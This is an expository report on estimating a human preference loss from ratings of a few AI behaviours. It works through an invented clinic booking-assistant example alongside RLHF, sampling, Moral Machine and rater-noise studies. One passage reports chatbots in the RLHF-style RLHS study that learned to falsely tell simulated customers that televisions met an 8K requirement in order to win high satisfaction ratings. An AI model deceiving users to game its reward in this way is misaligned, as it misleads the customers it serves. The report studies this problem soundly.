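# Estimating a human preference loss from a questionnaire about a few AI behaviours, and how far it can specify values

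## What is estimated, and from what

A preference loss is a number that measures how bad people judge a given behaviour of an AI system to be. Designers want this number for every behaviour the system could show, but they can collect it for only a few. So they ask people to rate descriptions of a small set of behaviours, then fit a function that predicts the ratings of the rest. The method belongs to AI alignment, which Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, describe as making AI systems act in line with what people intend and value.

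Designers learn the rule from people's judgements because they cannot write it down. Most people can say roughly how acceptable a described action is, but hardly anyone can state in advance a formula that gives the right verdict on every action in every situation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) attributes the turn to learned evaluation to this difference, which it explains by the tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs behind such judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The rule would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Nobody knows how to write that function, and a simple approximation often yields a robot that scores well without doing what its owners wanted.

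People's verdicts on concrete cases carry information about the rule that a list of their priorities leaves out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who first stated how much seven qualities of an AI answer mattered to them (factuality, safety, creativity and so on) and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Features that the survey had left out, such as length, formatting and refusal language, tracked the scores at least as closely as the text measures built to match the seven qualities. People who ranked a quality highly did favour models that other participants perceived as strong in it, but personal information of any kind improved the prediction of a person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

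### The clinic's booking assistant

The following example and its numbers are invented. A clinic wants an AI assistant to manage its appointments, and patients care about two features of the assistant's conduct. One is the share *a* of booking changes that it makes without asking the patient. The other is the share *d* of patient details that it passes to other clinics, which may help it find an earlier slot. A behaviour is a pair (*a*, *d*), with both shares between 0 and 1. The clinic describes six behaviours to its patients and collects six ratings, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

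| Behaviour (*a*, *d*) | What the assistant does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | asks about every change, passes on nothing | 0.70 |
| (0.5, 0) | makes half the changes without asking, passes on nothing | 0.55 |
| (1, 0) | makes every change without asking, passes on nothing | 0.40 |
| (0, 0.5) | asks about every change, passes on half the details | 0.55 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | makes half the changes without asking, passes on half the details | 0.40 |
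| (0, 1) | asks about every change, passes on all the details | 0.40 |

These patients evidently find the most cautious assistant tiresome, and their ratings improve as either share, *a* or *d*, goes up. None of the questions covered an assistant with both a high *a* and a high *d*. Such an assistant might move a patient to a clinic she has never heard of, where the staff already have her file. The six ratings are compatible with her being pleased to be seen sooner or being appalled.

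The example is enough to fix the vocabulary. A *behaviour* is one complete way an AI system might act in a situation, as described to the people who rate it. Write *B* for the set of all behaviours under consideration, which for the clinic is the whole square of pairs (*a*, *d*). The *preference loss* L gives each behaviour *b* in *B* a number L(*b*) between 0 and 1. This is the quantity the designers want, and nobody observes it directly. The *rated behaviours* b₁, …, bₙ are the few that appear in the questionnaire (here n = 6), and each of them has an answer

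yᵢ = L(bᵢ) + eᵢ.

The error eᵢ covers anything that makes the answer differ from the loss, such as a misread sentence, a hasty click, or a personal idea of what 0.4 means. The *estimated loss*, L̂, is the function the designers fit to the answers. It assigns a number to every behaviour in *B*, including those nobody rated.

L̂ can be wrong at a rated behaviour because the answer there was inaccurate. At an unrated behaviour, it can also be wrong because no answer constrains it directly, so its value depends on the kind of function the designers chose to fit. More respondents or clearer questions reduce the errors eᵢ, but they do much less to improve L̂ in a corner of the square that no question covered.

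The definition makes the substantial assumption that a single number L(*b*) exists. Patients disagree, so somebody has to decide whose judgement L represents. Even an accurate record of what people prefer may not fully capture what they value.

### The same idea in the training of language models

The best-known method similar to such a questionnaire is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. The contractors said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A neural network learned a reward function, which scores behaviour, to fit these choices. Meanwhile, the program controlling the robot or playing the game trained to maximise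 the predicted reward, and the contractors compared clips of its new attempts.

In the experiments reported in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human raters used between thirty minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious formula. The paper credits the basic approach to earlier work by Akrour and colleagues and presents scaling it up as its own contribution.

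The procedure has since become standard for language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. Some developers adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls these methods direct alignment algorithms.

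In RLHF, raters see actual outputs and usually pick the better of two, whereas the clinic's patients read a summary of conduct and give a number. The inference problem is much the same. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a sparse set of judgements has to generalise to responses nobody rated, to prompts outside the collection, and to people who were not annotators. In the clinic, these are the unrated pairs (*a*, *d*), next year's booking requests, and the patients who never filled in the form.

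### Losses, rewards and utilities

The RLHF literature mostly uses rewards or utilities, which are high when conduct is good, rather than losses, which are high when conduct is bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, r(*b*) = 1 − L(*b*), so the assistant that always asks and passes on nothing has a loss of 0.70 and a reward of 0.30. The two functions contain the same information, and minimising the expected loss maximises the expected reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the loss in reinforcement learning as the expected negative reward.

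The units need more care. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best course of action unchanged, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes, and for many purposes that makes the scale a matter of convention. Comparisons also leave the zero point open. In the standard model that Liu and colleagues set out, the probability that a rater prefers output *y* to output *y′* is

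σ(r(*y*) − r(*y′*)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show whether an output is good or only better than the alternative. Christiano and colleagues handled this by shifting and rescaling their fitted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread.

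If raters understand the endpoints of a fixed scale alike, a rating of 0.40 means something by itself, and a clinic can sensibly set 0.5 as the most it will tolerate. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibrated scale like this in a mathematical model of misaligned AI, with 0 for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best. In its example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. Letting both trains run straight has a value of 0.9, diverting one has a value of 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash, which has a value of 0. Subtracting each value from 1 gives losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. However, the paper's function scores states of the world, such as the crash, whereas a preference loss scores conduct.

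### Description, behaviour and consequences

A patient who fills in the clinic's form reads a sentence describing a behaviour that would affect people's health and privacy if the assistant carried it out. The loss L is assigned to the behaviour, but the patient's answer depends on the sentence and on whatever consequences it brings to mind.

Raters can misjudge a behaviour even when they watch it on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a case in which evaluators watching videos of a robot hand sometimes believed it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it, and so approved the wrong behaviour. A written summary leaves even more room for such mistakes. Suppose two assistants both make half of their changes without asking, but one moves only routine check-ups while the other moves chemotherapy sessions. Both fit the description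 (0.5, 0), but patients would probably not rate them alike if they knew the difference. The example therefore idealises when it treats (*a*, *d*) as the complete behaviour.

People can also judge an imagined event differently from a real one. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a study of trolley problems (dilemmas about harming one person to spare others), included a small game show, first as a story and then as an event the researchers staged. In both versions, people's views on pressing a button to harm the target depended on whether the target was a player or an audience member, but the effect went in opposite directions.

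Judging an output by its consequences is also difficult because a rater has to predict them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system's output is useful only through what happens after someone acts on it, and that the output can itself distort the rater's prediction. The researchers trained shopping chatbots to please simulated customers. A customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the stated requirement, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions met a request for 8K resolution when none of them did. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and utility both rose. Language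 models played the customers in these training runs, which limits what the results show about people, but the paper reports that the second method also did better in an online study with human participants.

The patients' rating of 0.40 for passing on all their details may rest on a guess about what the other clinics do with those details. If the guess is wrong, the patients may have reported their opinion honestly and accurately but rated something that will never happen. The clinic could include the expected consequences in the description, but it would need to know what they are.

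### Target, filter and test

A *specification* is a statement of what a system should do. Designers can use an estimated loss as a specification by making it a target to optimise, a filter or a test. In each case the estimate is a *proxy*, a function they use in place of the true preference loss.

When the estimate is used as a **target**, training minimises it. The clinic's engineers would let the assistant vary *a* and *d* anywhere in the square until L̂ is as low as it will go. The last stage of RLHF also uses an estimate as a target. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, it maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. The penalty is there partly because the reward model is imperfect and a system can exploit its weak points.

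As a **filter**, the estimate chooses among candidates produced by something else. If a supplier offers the clinic assistants at (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and L̂ agrees with the ratings, the clinic takes the last, at 0.40. In best-of-N sampling, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, a language model writes N answers, a reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. A filter and a target differ in degree, since picking the best of a very large N is itself a search for whatever the estimate scores best.

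The clinic can use the estimate as a **test**, which passes or fails a finished assistant without changing it. The clinic runs the assistant on a month of booking requests, averages L̂ over what it does, and compares the result with a pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.5, an assistant that behaves as (0.5, 0) fails with 0.55, and one that behaves as (1, 0) passes with 0.40. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua build their theory from tests of this form, each with its own loss, distribution of cases and threshold. They call such a test a "proxy", but this report calls it a *requirement*. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how likely it is to collide in hazardous situations. Once the car meets a requirement, doing better on it brings no extra credit, so smooth driving on a wide road cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian.

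Where L̂ has to be accurate depends on how it is used. If it is used to test a finished system, it must be accurate on average over the behaviours that system shows. If it is used to filter candidates, it only has to rank them correctly, even if every value is too high by the same amount. Using it as a target is the most demanding, because optimisation can lead the system to any behaviour it is able to produce, including those in the corner of the square that no patient has rated.

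## Choosing the behaviours to ask about

None of the clinic's six behaviours falls in the quarter of the square where both shares exceed one half. If six pairs of shares had been drawn uniformly at random, there would have been an 82% chance of at least one falling there. Designers must decide how to describe a behaviour, where to get the descriptions, and how to sample the ones that people will rate.

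### Features, scenarios and recorded outputs

The most compact description of a behaviour is a list of features, like the clinic's pair (*a*, *d*). It places every behaviour, rated or not, in one space, so designers can predict the loss of an unrated behaviour from its rated neighbours. However, the estimate then treats any two behaviours with the same features as equally bad. A short list also influences what raters pay attention to. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that people who face a schematic choice will "latch onto whatever features are presented". If a form identifies someone only as homeless, raters have little other information and may treat homelessness as relevant.

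A full text scenario can include more detail, such as that the appointment is for chemotherapy or that the patient asked last week not to be moved. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, say that text still lacks situational cues, emotional engagement, and an interpretation that all respondents share. They compared written and audio-visual versions of ordinary traffic scenes, varying the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether a collision followed. In one of their two studies, 231 professional ethicists read text and another 226 watched video clips. The driver's character influenced judgements strongly and consistently across the studies, while the effects of obeying the rules and of a collision were less robust. Switching medium changed these effects in mixed directions, so video is not simply a more accurate version of text.

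Scenario writers also have to decide whether to reveal the outcome. *Morality on the road*, an earlier study of written traffic scenes, included the actual consequences and lists this as a limitation. Respondents may judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk, an effect philosophers call moral luck. An AI system has to act before the outcome is known, so a description meant to elicit the loss of its conduct should state the risk but not the outcome.

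A questionnaire can use recorded outputs of a real system, so that raters judge the text itself instead of a summary. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset has 35,331 records, each containing a prompt, a model's response and separate scores for several qualities. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it in experiments on how the choice of responses affects training. Such records don't include what happens after someone acts on a response, or anything the system has not yet done.

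### Where the items come from

A system's own outputs are cheap to collect and realistic, but they cover only the system's present habits. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives this a precise form. Suppose people compare responses that a base model wrote, and developers fit a reward r̂ to the comparisons. The usual training step then gives response *y* a probability proportional to

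π₀(*y*) · exp(η r̂(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) is its probability under the base model and η sets how strongly the reward counts. A response with π₀(*y*) = 0 stays at zero whatever its reward. Kang proves that a perfect fit pins down the reward, apart from its arbitrary zero point, on the responses that the base model can produce. The proof covers nothing beyond them.

That does little harm while the system stays within this range. Real language models give almost any string some tiny probability, though, so in practice the range covers only outputs that turn up in a few thousand samples. If the clinic switches to another supplier's assistant, ratings of the old one's outputs may provide little information about the new one.

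People can write scenarios about behaviour that no system has shown yet, but only the behaviour they think of, and they tend to think of dramatic situations. Cecchini and colleagues note that most research on moral judgements of automated vehicles has used dilemmas in which somebody must be sacrificed, while lane changes, merging and intersections have received far less attention.

A generator can produce far more items than a person could write. A simple program that combines attributes covers only the combinations of the attributes it is given, but it covers all of them. A language model can add plausible detail, but its training and prompt then affect which situations come up, and the designers rarely know how likely it is to generate each one. The designers also have to check that the scenarios make sense before asking anyone to rate them.

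### Random draws, hand-picked hazards and strata

Suppose the clinic has a log of 100,000 cases that a trial version of the assistant handled. In 1 case out of 1,000, the assistant cancelled a treatment that could not wait. The clinic draws 300 cases at random and asks patients to rate them. The probability that the sample contains no such cancellation is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The clinic would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one cancellation. The mean of the 300 randomly sampled ratings is still a good estimate of the mean loss over the log. No loss exceeds 1, so the cancellations can add at most 0.001 to that mean, and missing them barely affects it. For the same reason, the mean is a poor way to detect them.

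The clinic's nurses could instead write down 50 dangerous cases from memory and ask patients to rate them all. The ratings would show how bad patients think each case is, but their mean would describe only the nurses' list and would change if other nurses wrote it.

The clinic can get both kinds of information from 300 ratings by splitting the log into groups, or *strata*, and sampling from each. A search for cancelled urgent treatments finds 100 cases, which form the hazard stratum, and the rest form the ordinary stratum. The clinic draws 50 cases at random from the hazard stratum and 250 from the ordinary one. The mean ratings here are again invented.

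| Stratum | Share of the log | Cases rated | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent treatment cancelled | 0.001 | 50 | 0.90 |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 250 | 0.45 |

The plain mean of all 300 ratings is 0.525, which would fail the clinic's pass mark of 0.5. But hazards make up a sixth of the sample and only a thousandth of the log. Weighting each stratum's mean by its share of the log corrects for this:

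0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.45 ≈ 0.450.

More generally, if designers want an average over a distribution p but sample behaviours from another distribution q, they multiply the rating of behaviour *b* by p(*b*)/q(*b*) before averaging. In the example, each hazard rating gets a weight of 0.006 and each ordinary rating a weight of about 1.2.

The correction works only if designers know the shares. If they undersample a common stratum, its few ratings get large weights, and a single careless answer can move the result. Where q(*b*) is zero, no weight helps, so the clinic cannot reweight its original six ratings to cover the corner of the square that it never sampled. The hazard stratum has a similar gap, because it contains only the kind of hazard that somebody thought to search for. Once designers have fitted a first function, they can also use it to choose later questions.

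With the correct weights, the assistant passes at 0.450 while still cancelling one urgent treatment in a thousand cases. This is a good reason to set a separate requirement for hazardous situations, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do. The 50 random draws from the hazard stratum can be used to check that requirement, because their mean estimates the loss over all 100 hazardous cases in the log.

### How the sample changes what a system learns

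With comparisons, the choice of items can change the ranking itself, even when the data are unlimited and free of error. Chen and colleagues show this for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), one of the direct alignment algorithms that do without a reward model. Take one prompt with a fixed set of possible responses. Let P_ij be the probability that people prefer response *i* to response *j*, and μ_j the probability with which the designers draw response *j* for comparison. If the model starts with no favourite, IPO gives response *i* a probability proportional to

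exp(β Σ_j P_ij μ_j),

where a larger β lets training move the model further from its starting point. The sum is the response's average win rate against the responses in the sample, so a response can score well because it met weak opponents.

In an invented example, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. If the designers draw all three equally often, A has an average win rate of 0.567 and B has 0.617, so the trained model favours B, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If preferences stay the same but the designers draw C only 10% of the time and A and B 45% each, A scores 0.555 and B 0.500, so the model favours A.

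Chen and colleagues prove that no sampling distribution fixed in advance ranks such a majority favourite first for every pattern of preferences. Even when majorities rank all the responses consistently, for some patterns the best response can land anywhere except last, depending on the sample. For each pattern with a majority favourite, some distribution does rank that favourite first, and the distributions in their proof draw preferred responses more often. But choosing one requires some knowledge of the preferences that the designers are collecting data to discover, a problem Chen and colleagues leave open.

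The ranking is safe under any sampling distribution if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that when people prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as either of the other two. The standard model of comparisons, in which only the difference between two rewards matters, has this property, so the risk to the ranking depends on how well that model describes real raters. Even when the ranking is safe, sampling can affect the result. Under some further conditions on the preferences, sampling the better responses more often widens the gaps between them, and the trained model's output becomes less varied and more concentrated on the highest-ranked responses.

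Developers who draw each new round of comparisons from the latest model can amplify these effects. In Chen and colleagues' equations, this process can circle without settling when preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), and it can collapse onto a single response when they are strongly transitive. The researchers ran the equations on sets of four HelpSteer responses, 118 of them cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive. More aggressive updates, or heavier reliance on the latest model, increased both the circling and the collapse. The 118 cyclic sets don't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic, because the researchers compared each pair of responses on a quality picked at random for that pair.

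The clinic asks for ratings on a fixed scale, so a behaviour's score does not depend in this way on which other behaviours it is compared with. The choice of behaviours still affects the estimate, because a fit that minimises the total error over the rated behaviours will be closest where most of them are concentrated.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on what is probably the largest questionnaire yet about hypothetical machine behaviour. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each choice spared one group of one to five characters and killed another. The 20 possible characters included children, doctors, criminals, homeless people, dogs and cats.

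A program built the dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random. The program drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six dimensions: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters. In each dilemma it also randomised which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The six dimensions worked as strata, so every session contained two dilemmas about age, for example, even if random mixes of characters would rarely have isolated it.

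The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. That is roughly one and a half for each possible dilemma, so the researchers had to pool answers. For each attribute, they computed how much it changed the probability of being spared, averaged over all the other attributes. Being young rather than old raised that probability by 0.49. This figure is an average over the program's mix of dilemmas, and nobody can reweight it to match real roads because, as Awad and colleagues concede, it is extremely hard to estimate how often such dilemmas occur. They argue that society needs rules for these cases however rare they are.

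They also acknowledge that their scenarios left out the uncertainty a real car would involve about who the characters are and what will happen to them. The scenarios also never asked respondents to imagine a relationship to the characters, such as being their spouse or relative.

Himmelreich (2018), a philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, objects to the focus on tragic dilemmas and thinks that everyday crosswalks, turns and intersections raise harder and broader questions. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the dilemmas against several arguments for ignoring them, including that they will not happen. A questionnaire could accommodate both positions by including both dilemmas and everyday cases, which the Moral Machine did not do.

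Jaques thinks the deeper problem is that each question describes a single event, whereas a car's program is a policy. Sparing a child at the expense of an elderly person may look right in one case, but as a rule for every car it would make a supermarket car park, where children dart about, so dangerous for elderly people that they could no longer go shopping. This objection applies less to the clinic's form, which already asks about a policy because it describes shares of all changes and all details.

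*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested how leaving out an answer affects the results. It asked people in the United States and Britain how cars should treat different groups, and gave some of them the extra option of treating both groups equally. When that option was absent, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when it was offered, 97.9% chose equal treatment. In a reply, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the equal option did not contain the word "kill" while the others did. When Bigman and Gray worded the equal option less favourably in a second study, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

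The reply also drew on sliders that 585,531 Moral Machine users had set after making their decisions, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. These users still favoured the young, but their most common setting for social status was equality, even though they had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, which may have discouraged some users from moving it. On status, at least, designers relying on the dilemmas alone would have inferred a preference that respondents rejected when they could set it directly.

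### Incomplete contracts

Adding more scenarios would fix some of these omissions but leave others that nobody has noticed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the problem with that of writing a complete contract, which has long been familiar to economists and lawyers. An ideal contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts never do. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting more terms costs money, and some circumstances are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a matter open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

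The paper finds a parallel for each of these reasons in reward design for AI systems, and concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Like a contract's written terms, a set of rated behaviours covers only the cases that somebody listed.

Society fills the gaps in a human contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't take vases into account. A worker who is paid per box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, walks around it. She knows that law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and that she could lose money, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke the vase.

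The designers couldn't just add a rule about vases either. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should probably let the vase break, unless the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that an aligned system must be able to predict which actions a community would judge wrongful in context. They distinguish this from learning preferences, because preferences belong to individuals, while norms emerge from how people in a group interact.

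A new receptionist at the clinic would already know not to send a patient's file to a strange clinic and book her in there without asking. The estimated loss for that behaviour, in the unrated corner of the square, isn't based on any such knowledge. The designers could try to follow Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield and assign a high loss to whatever a system predicts the community would condemn, but the paper offers no working method for making that prediction. If the system learned it from people's judgements of particular cases, somebody would still have to choose the cases.

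## Wording the questions and measuring the noise in the answers

The clinic's patients scored one description at a time. The clinic could instead have shown them two descriptions and asked which assistant they would rather have, or four and asked for the best and the worst. The format determines how much the designers can infer about the loss. Answers in every format contain errors, and asking more people reduces only some of them.

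### Ratings, choices, and best and worst

Designers can compare a rating directly with a pass mark only if patients use the scale in the same way. One patient may reserve 1 for a behaviour that kills somebody and rate nothing else above 0.6, while another gives 0.9 to anything that annoys her. Ratings can also hide small differences. Three of the clinic's behaviours ended up at 0.40, but patients might still have had a clear favourite if they had been made to choose between them.

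A choice between two behaviours can reveal that favourite, and it doesn't require patients to agree about what 0.4 means. It also tells the designers less, because it doesn't show whether a patient who chooses (1, 0) over (0.5, 0) finds it slightly better or far better. Six behaviours make 15 pairs, so asking about every pair would take 15 questions instead of six.

Asking for the best and worst of a set yields more comparisons per question. If a patient sees assistants A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, the designers learn five of the six pairwise preferences, all except B against C. However, she has to keep four descriptions in mind at once, which is hard if each is a paragraph long. Her answer also doesn't show how far apart the four are in her view, or whether she would accept even the best of them.

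Ratings and direct choices can contradict each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a 1971 experiment in which people chose one option over another but gave the other a higher number. A clinic that plans to use both formats should therefore ask patients about a few pairs in each and check that both give the same order.

### Turning choices into scores

To get losses from choices, designers can use the logistic formula from RLHF, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Written for losses, it gives the probability P that a person chooses behaviour *b* over *b′* as

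P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(L(*b′*) − L(*b*)))), or equivalently ln(P / (1 − P)) = k(L(*b′*) − L(*b*)).

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of the choice. The positive number k sets how sharply choices respond to a difference in loss. When k is close to zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they nearly always pick the behaviour with the lower loss.

Suppose 82% of patients choose (0.5, 0) over (0, 0), and 82% choose (1, 0) over (0.5, 0). The log-odds of 82% are about 1.5, so each step lowers kL by about 1.5. Together they lower it by about 3, so the model predicts that about 95% of patients will choose (1, 0) over (0, 0). If the clinic asks and only 70% do, no set of losses fits all three results, and the model is wrong for these patients.

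If the prediction holds, the choices still leave the losses open. Each row of this table reproduces all three percentages:

| k | Loss of (0, 0) | Loss of (0.5, 0) | Loss of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.40 |

At a pass mark of 0.5, two of the assistants fail in the first row, none in the second and one in the third. As with rewards, the choices don't determine the zero point, and they give the differences only in units of 1/k. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant has the same effect on predicted choices as changing how random the choices are. So a strong majority may mean that patients see a big difference, or that they see a small one and answer carefully.

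The zero point and the scale have to come from another kind of question. If patients also rate (0, 0) at 0.70 and (1, 0) at 0.40, the gap of 3/k must equal 0.30, so k is 10 and the loss of (0.5, 0) is 0.55. Every other score depends on these two ratings, so an error in either shifts or stretches the whole scale. The clinic could also ask which assistants patients would accept, which locates the pass mark among the scores but does not fix their scale.

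When nearly everyone chooses the same option, their choices are a poor measure of how much worse the other one is. The log-odds of 99% are 4.6 and those of 99.9% are 6.9, so a large difference in score depends on nine answers in a thousand. Almost every patient would choose an ordinary assistant over one that cancels urgent treatment, which ranks the two but hardly shows how bad the cancellations are. Asking patients to compare the cancellations with other serious failures, or to rate them, would show more.

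### Random and systematic error

Suppose the answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean of *n* independent answers then has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*, which is its typical distance from the mean of an unlimited number of such answers. With 16 raters, the standard error is 0.05. Halving it takes four times as many raters, so the clinic would need 64 to reach 0.025. It would need 400 to reach 0.01.

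It matters who gives the answers. Say the scatter combines a lasting difference between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and momentary lapses, with a standard deviation of 0.12. (Variances add, and 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.2².) Sixteen patients who answer once give a standard error of 0.05. Four patients who answer four times each also produce 16 answers, but the standard error is

√(0.16²/4 + 0.12²/16) ≈ 0.085,

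because repetition averages out a person's lapses and leaves her personal use of the scale as it was. For a precise mean, the clinic should ask new people. It still needs some repeats, since only they show how much of the scatter comes from lapses. Some of the rest may be real disagreement, which is not an error at all.

A systematic error pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. If the description makes a behaviour sound 0.1 better than it is, the typical error of the mean from *n* raters is √(0.1² + 0.2²/*n*), which is 0.11 with 16 raters and 0.10 with 1,600. The larger survey would be almost as wrong, even though it would look far more precise.

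Careful survey practice mostly reduces random error. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot to examine disagreements between raters before the main study. They also warn against defining a vague concept so tightly that raters stop using their own understanding of it. In a case they retell, researchers used detailed rules to sort television programmes by violence, aiming for high agreement between coders. The coders agreed with one another, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which many viewers probably would not have done.

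### Asking the same question again

The most direct way to measure lapses is to ask the same person the same question twice. Two studies did this with choices about which of two patients should receive a single donated kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described fictional patients by features such as the years of life each would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

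The researchers analysed 19 people in a first experiment and 52 in a second. In the second, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

Haste does not explain these changes well, because on each of the three divisive pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average, in one case 13.7 seconds against 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, with a weight for each feature, and found that people were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores. The model implies this, because a small difference in score produces choices close to an even split. Some instability therefore helps to measure how strong a preference is. If a person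 chooses the same patient 86% of the time, the gap between the patients' scores is about 1.8 in log-odds, but if they choose the same patient every time, we can tell only that the gap is large.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the design with more people and eight features. Of the 1,227 participants who passed every attention check, the analysis included the 404 who completed at least three sessions. They saw each of six repeated pairs twice per session. On average, they departed from their own more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on pairs with many trade-offs. Six to ten coin tosses would land on the less common side 34% to 38% of the time on average. People who stay for several sessions may be more consistent than those who leave, so the figures could understate instability in the wider group.

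A model with fixed scores can explain why answers to close pairs flip back and forth, but not why answers would drift over time. To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on new pairs. Models from two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median on how often they changed answers and on how much their fitted models changed. The error rate of a neural network trained on each person's choices was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

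Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or practice may have helped them work out what they thought. Designers would want to discount the later answers if participants were tired and prefer them if practice had helped. As Keswani and colleagues point out, designers can't distinguish these explanations from the choices alone, so a questionnaire that runs over several days should also ask people why they changed an answer.

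### Inconsistent raters and stricter raters

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing ratings datasets. In PRISM, where people score language models' responses, one person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. The measured frequency of such swings depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In the main analysis, scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 near-identical pairs rated by the same person (19.9%). In an appendix check that used the same similarity threshold but a far larger pool of pairs, the share was 54.9%.

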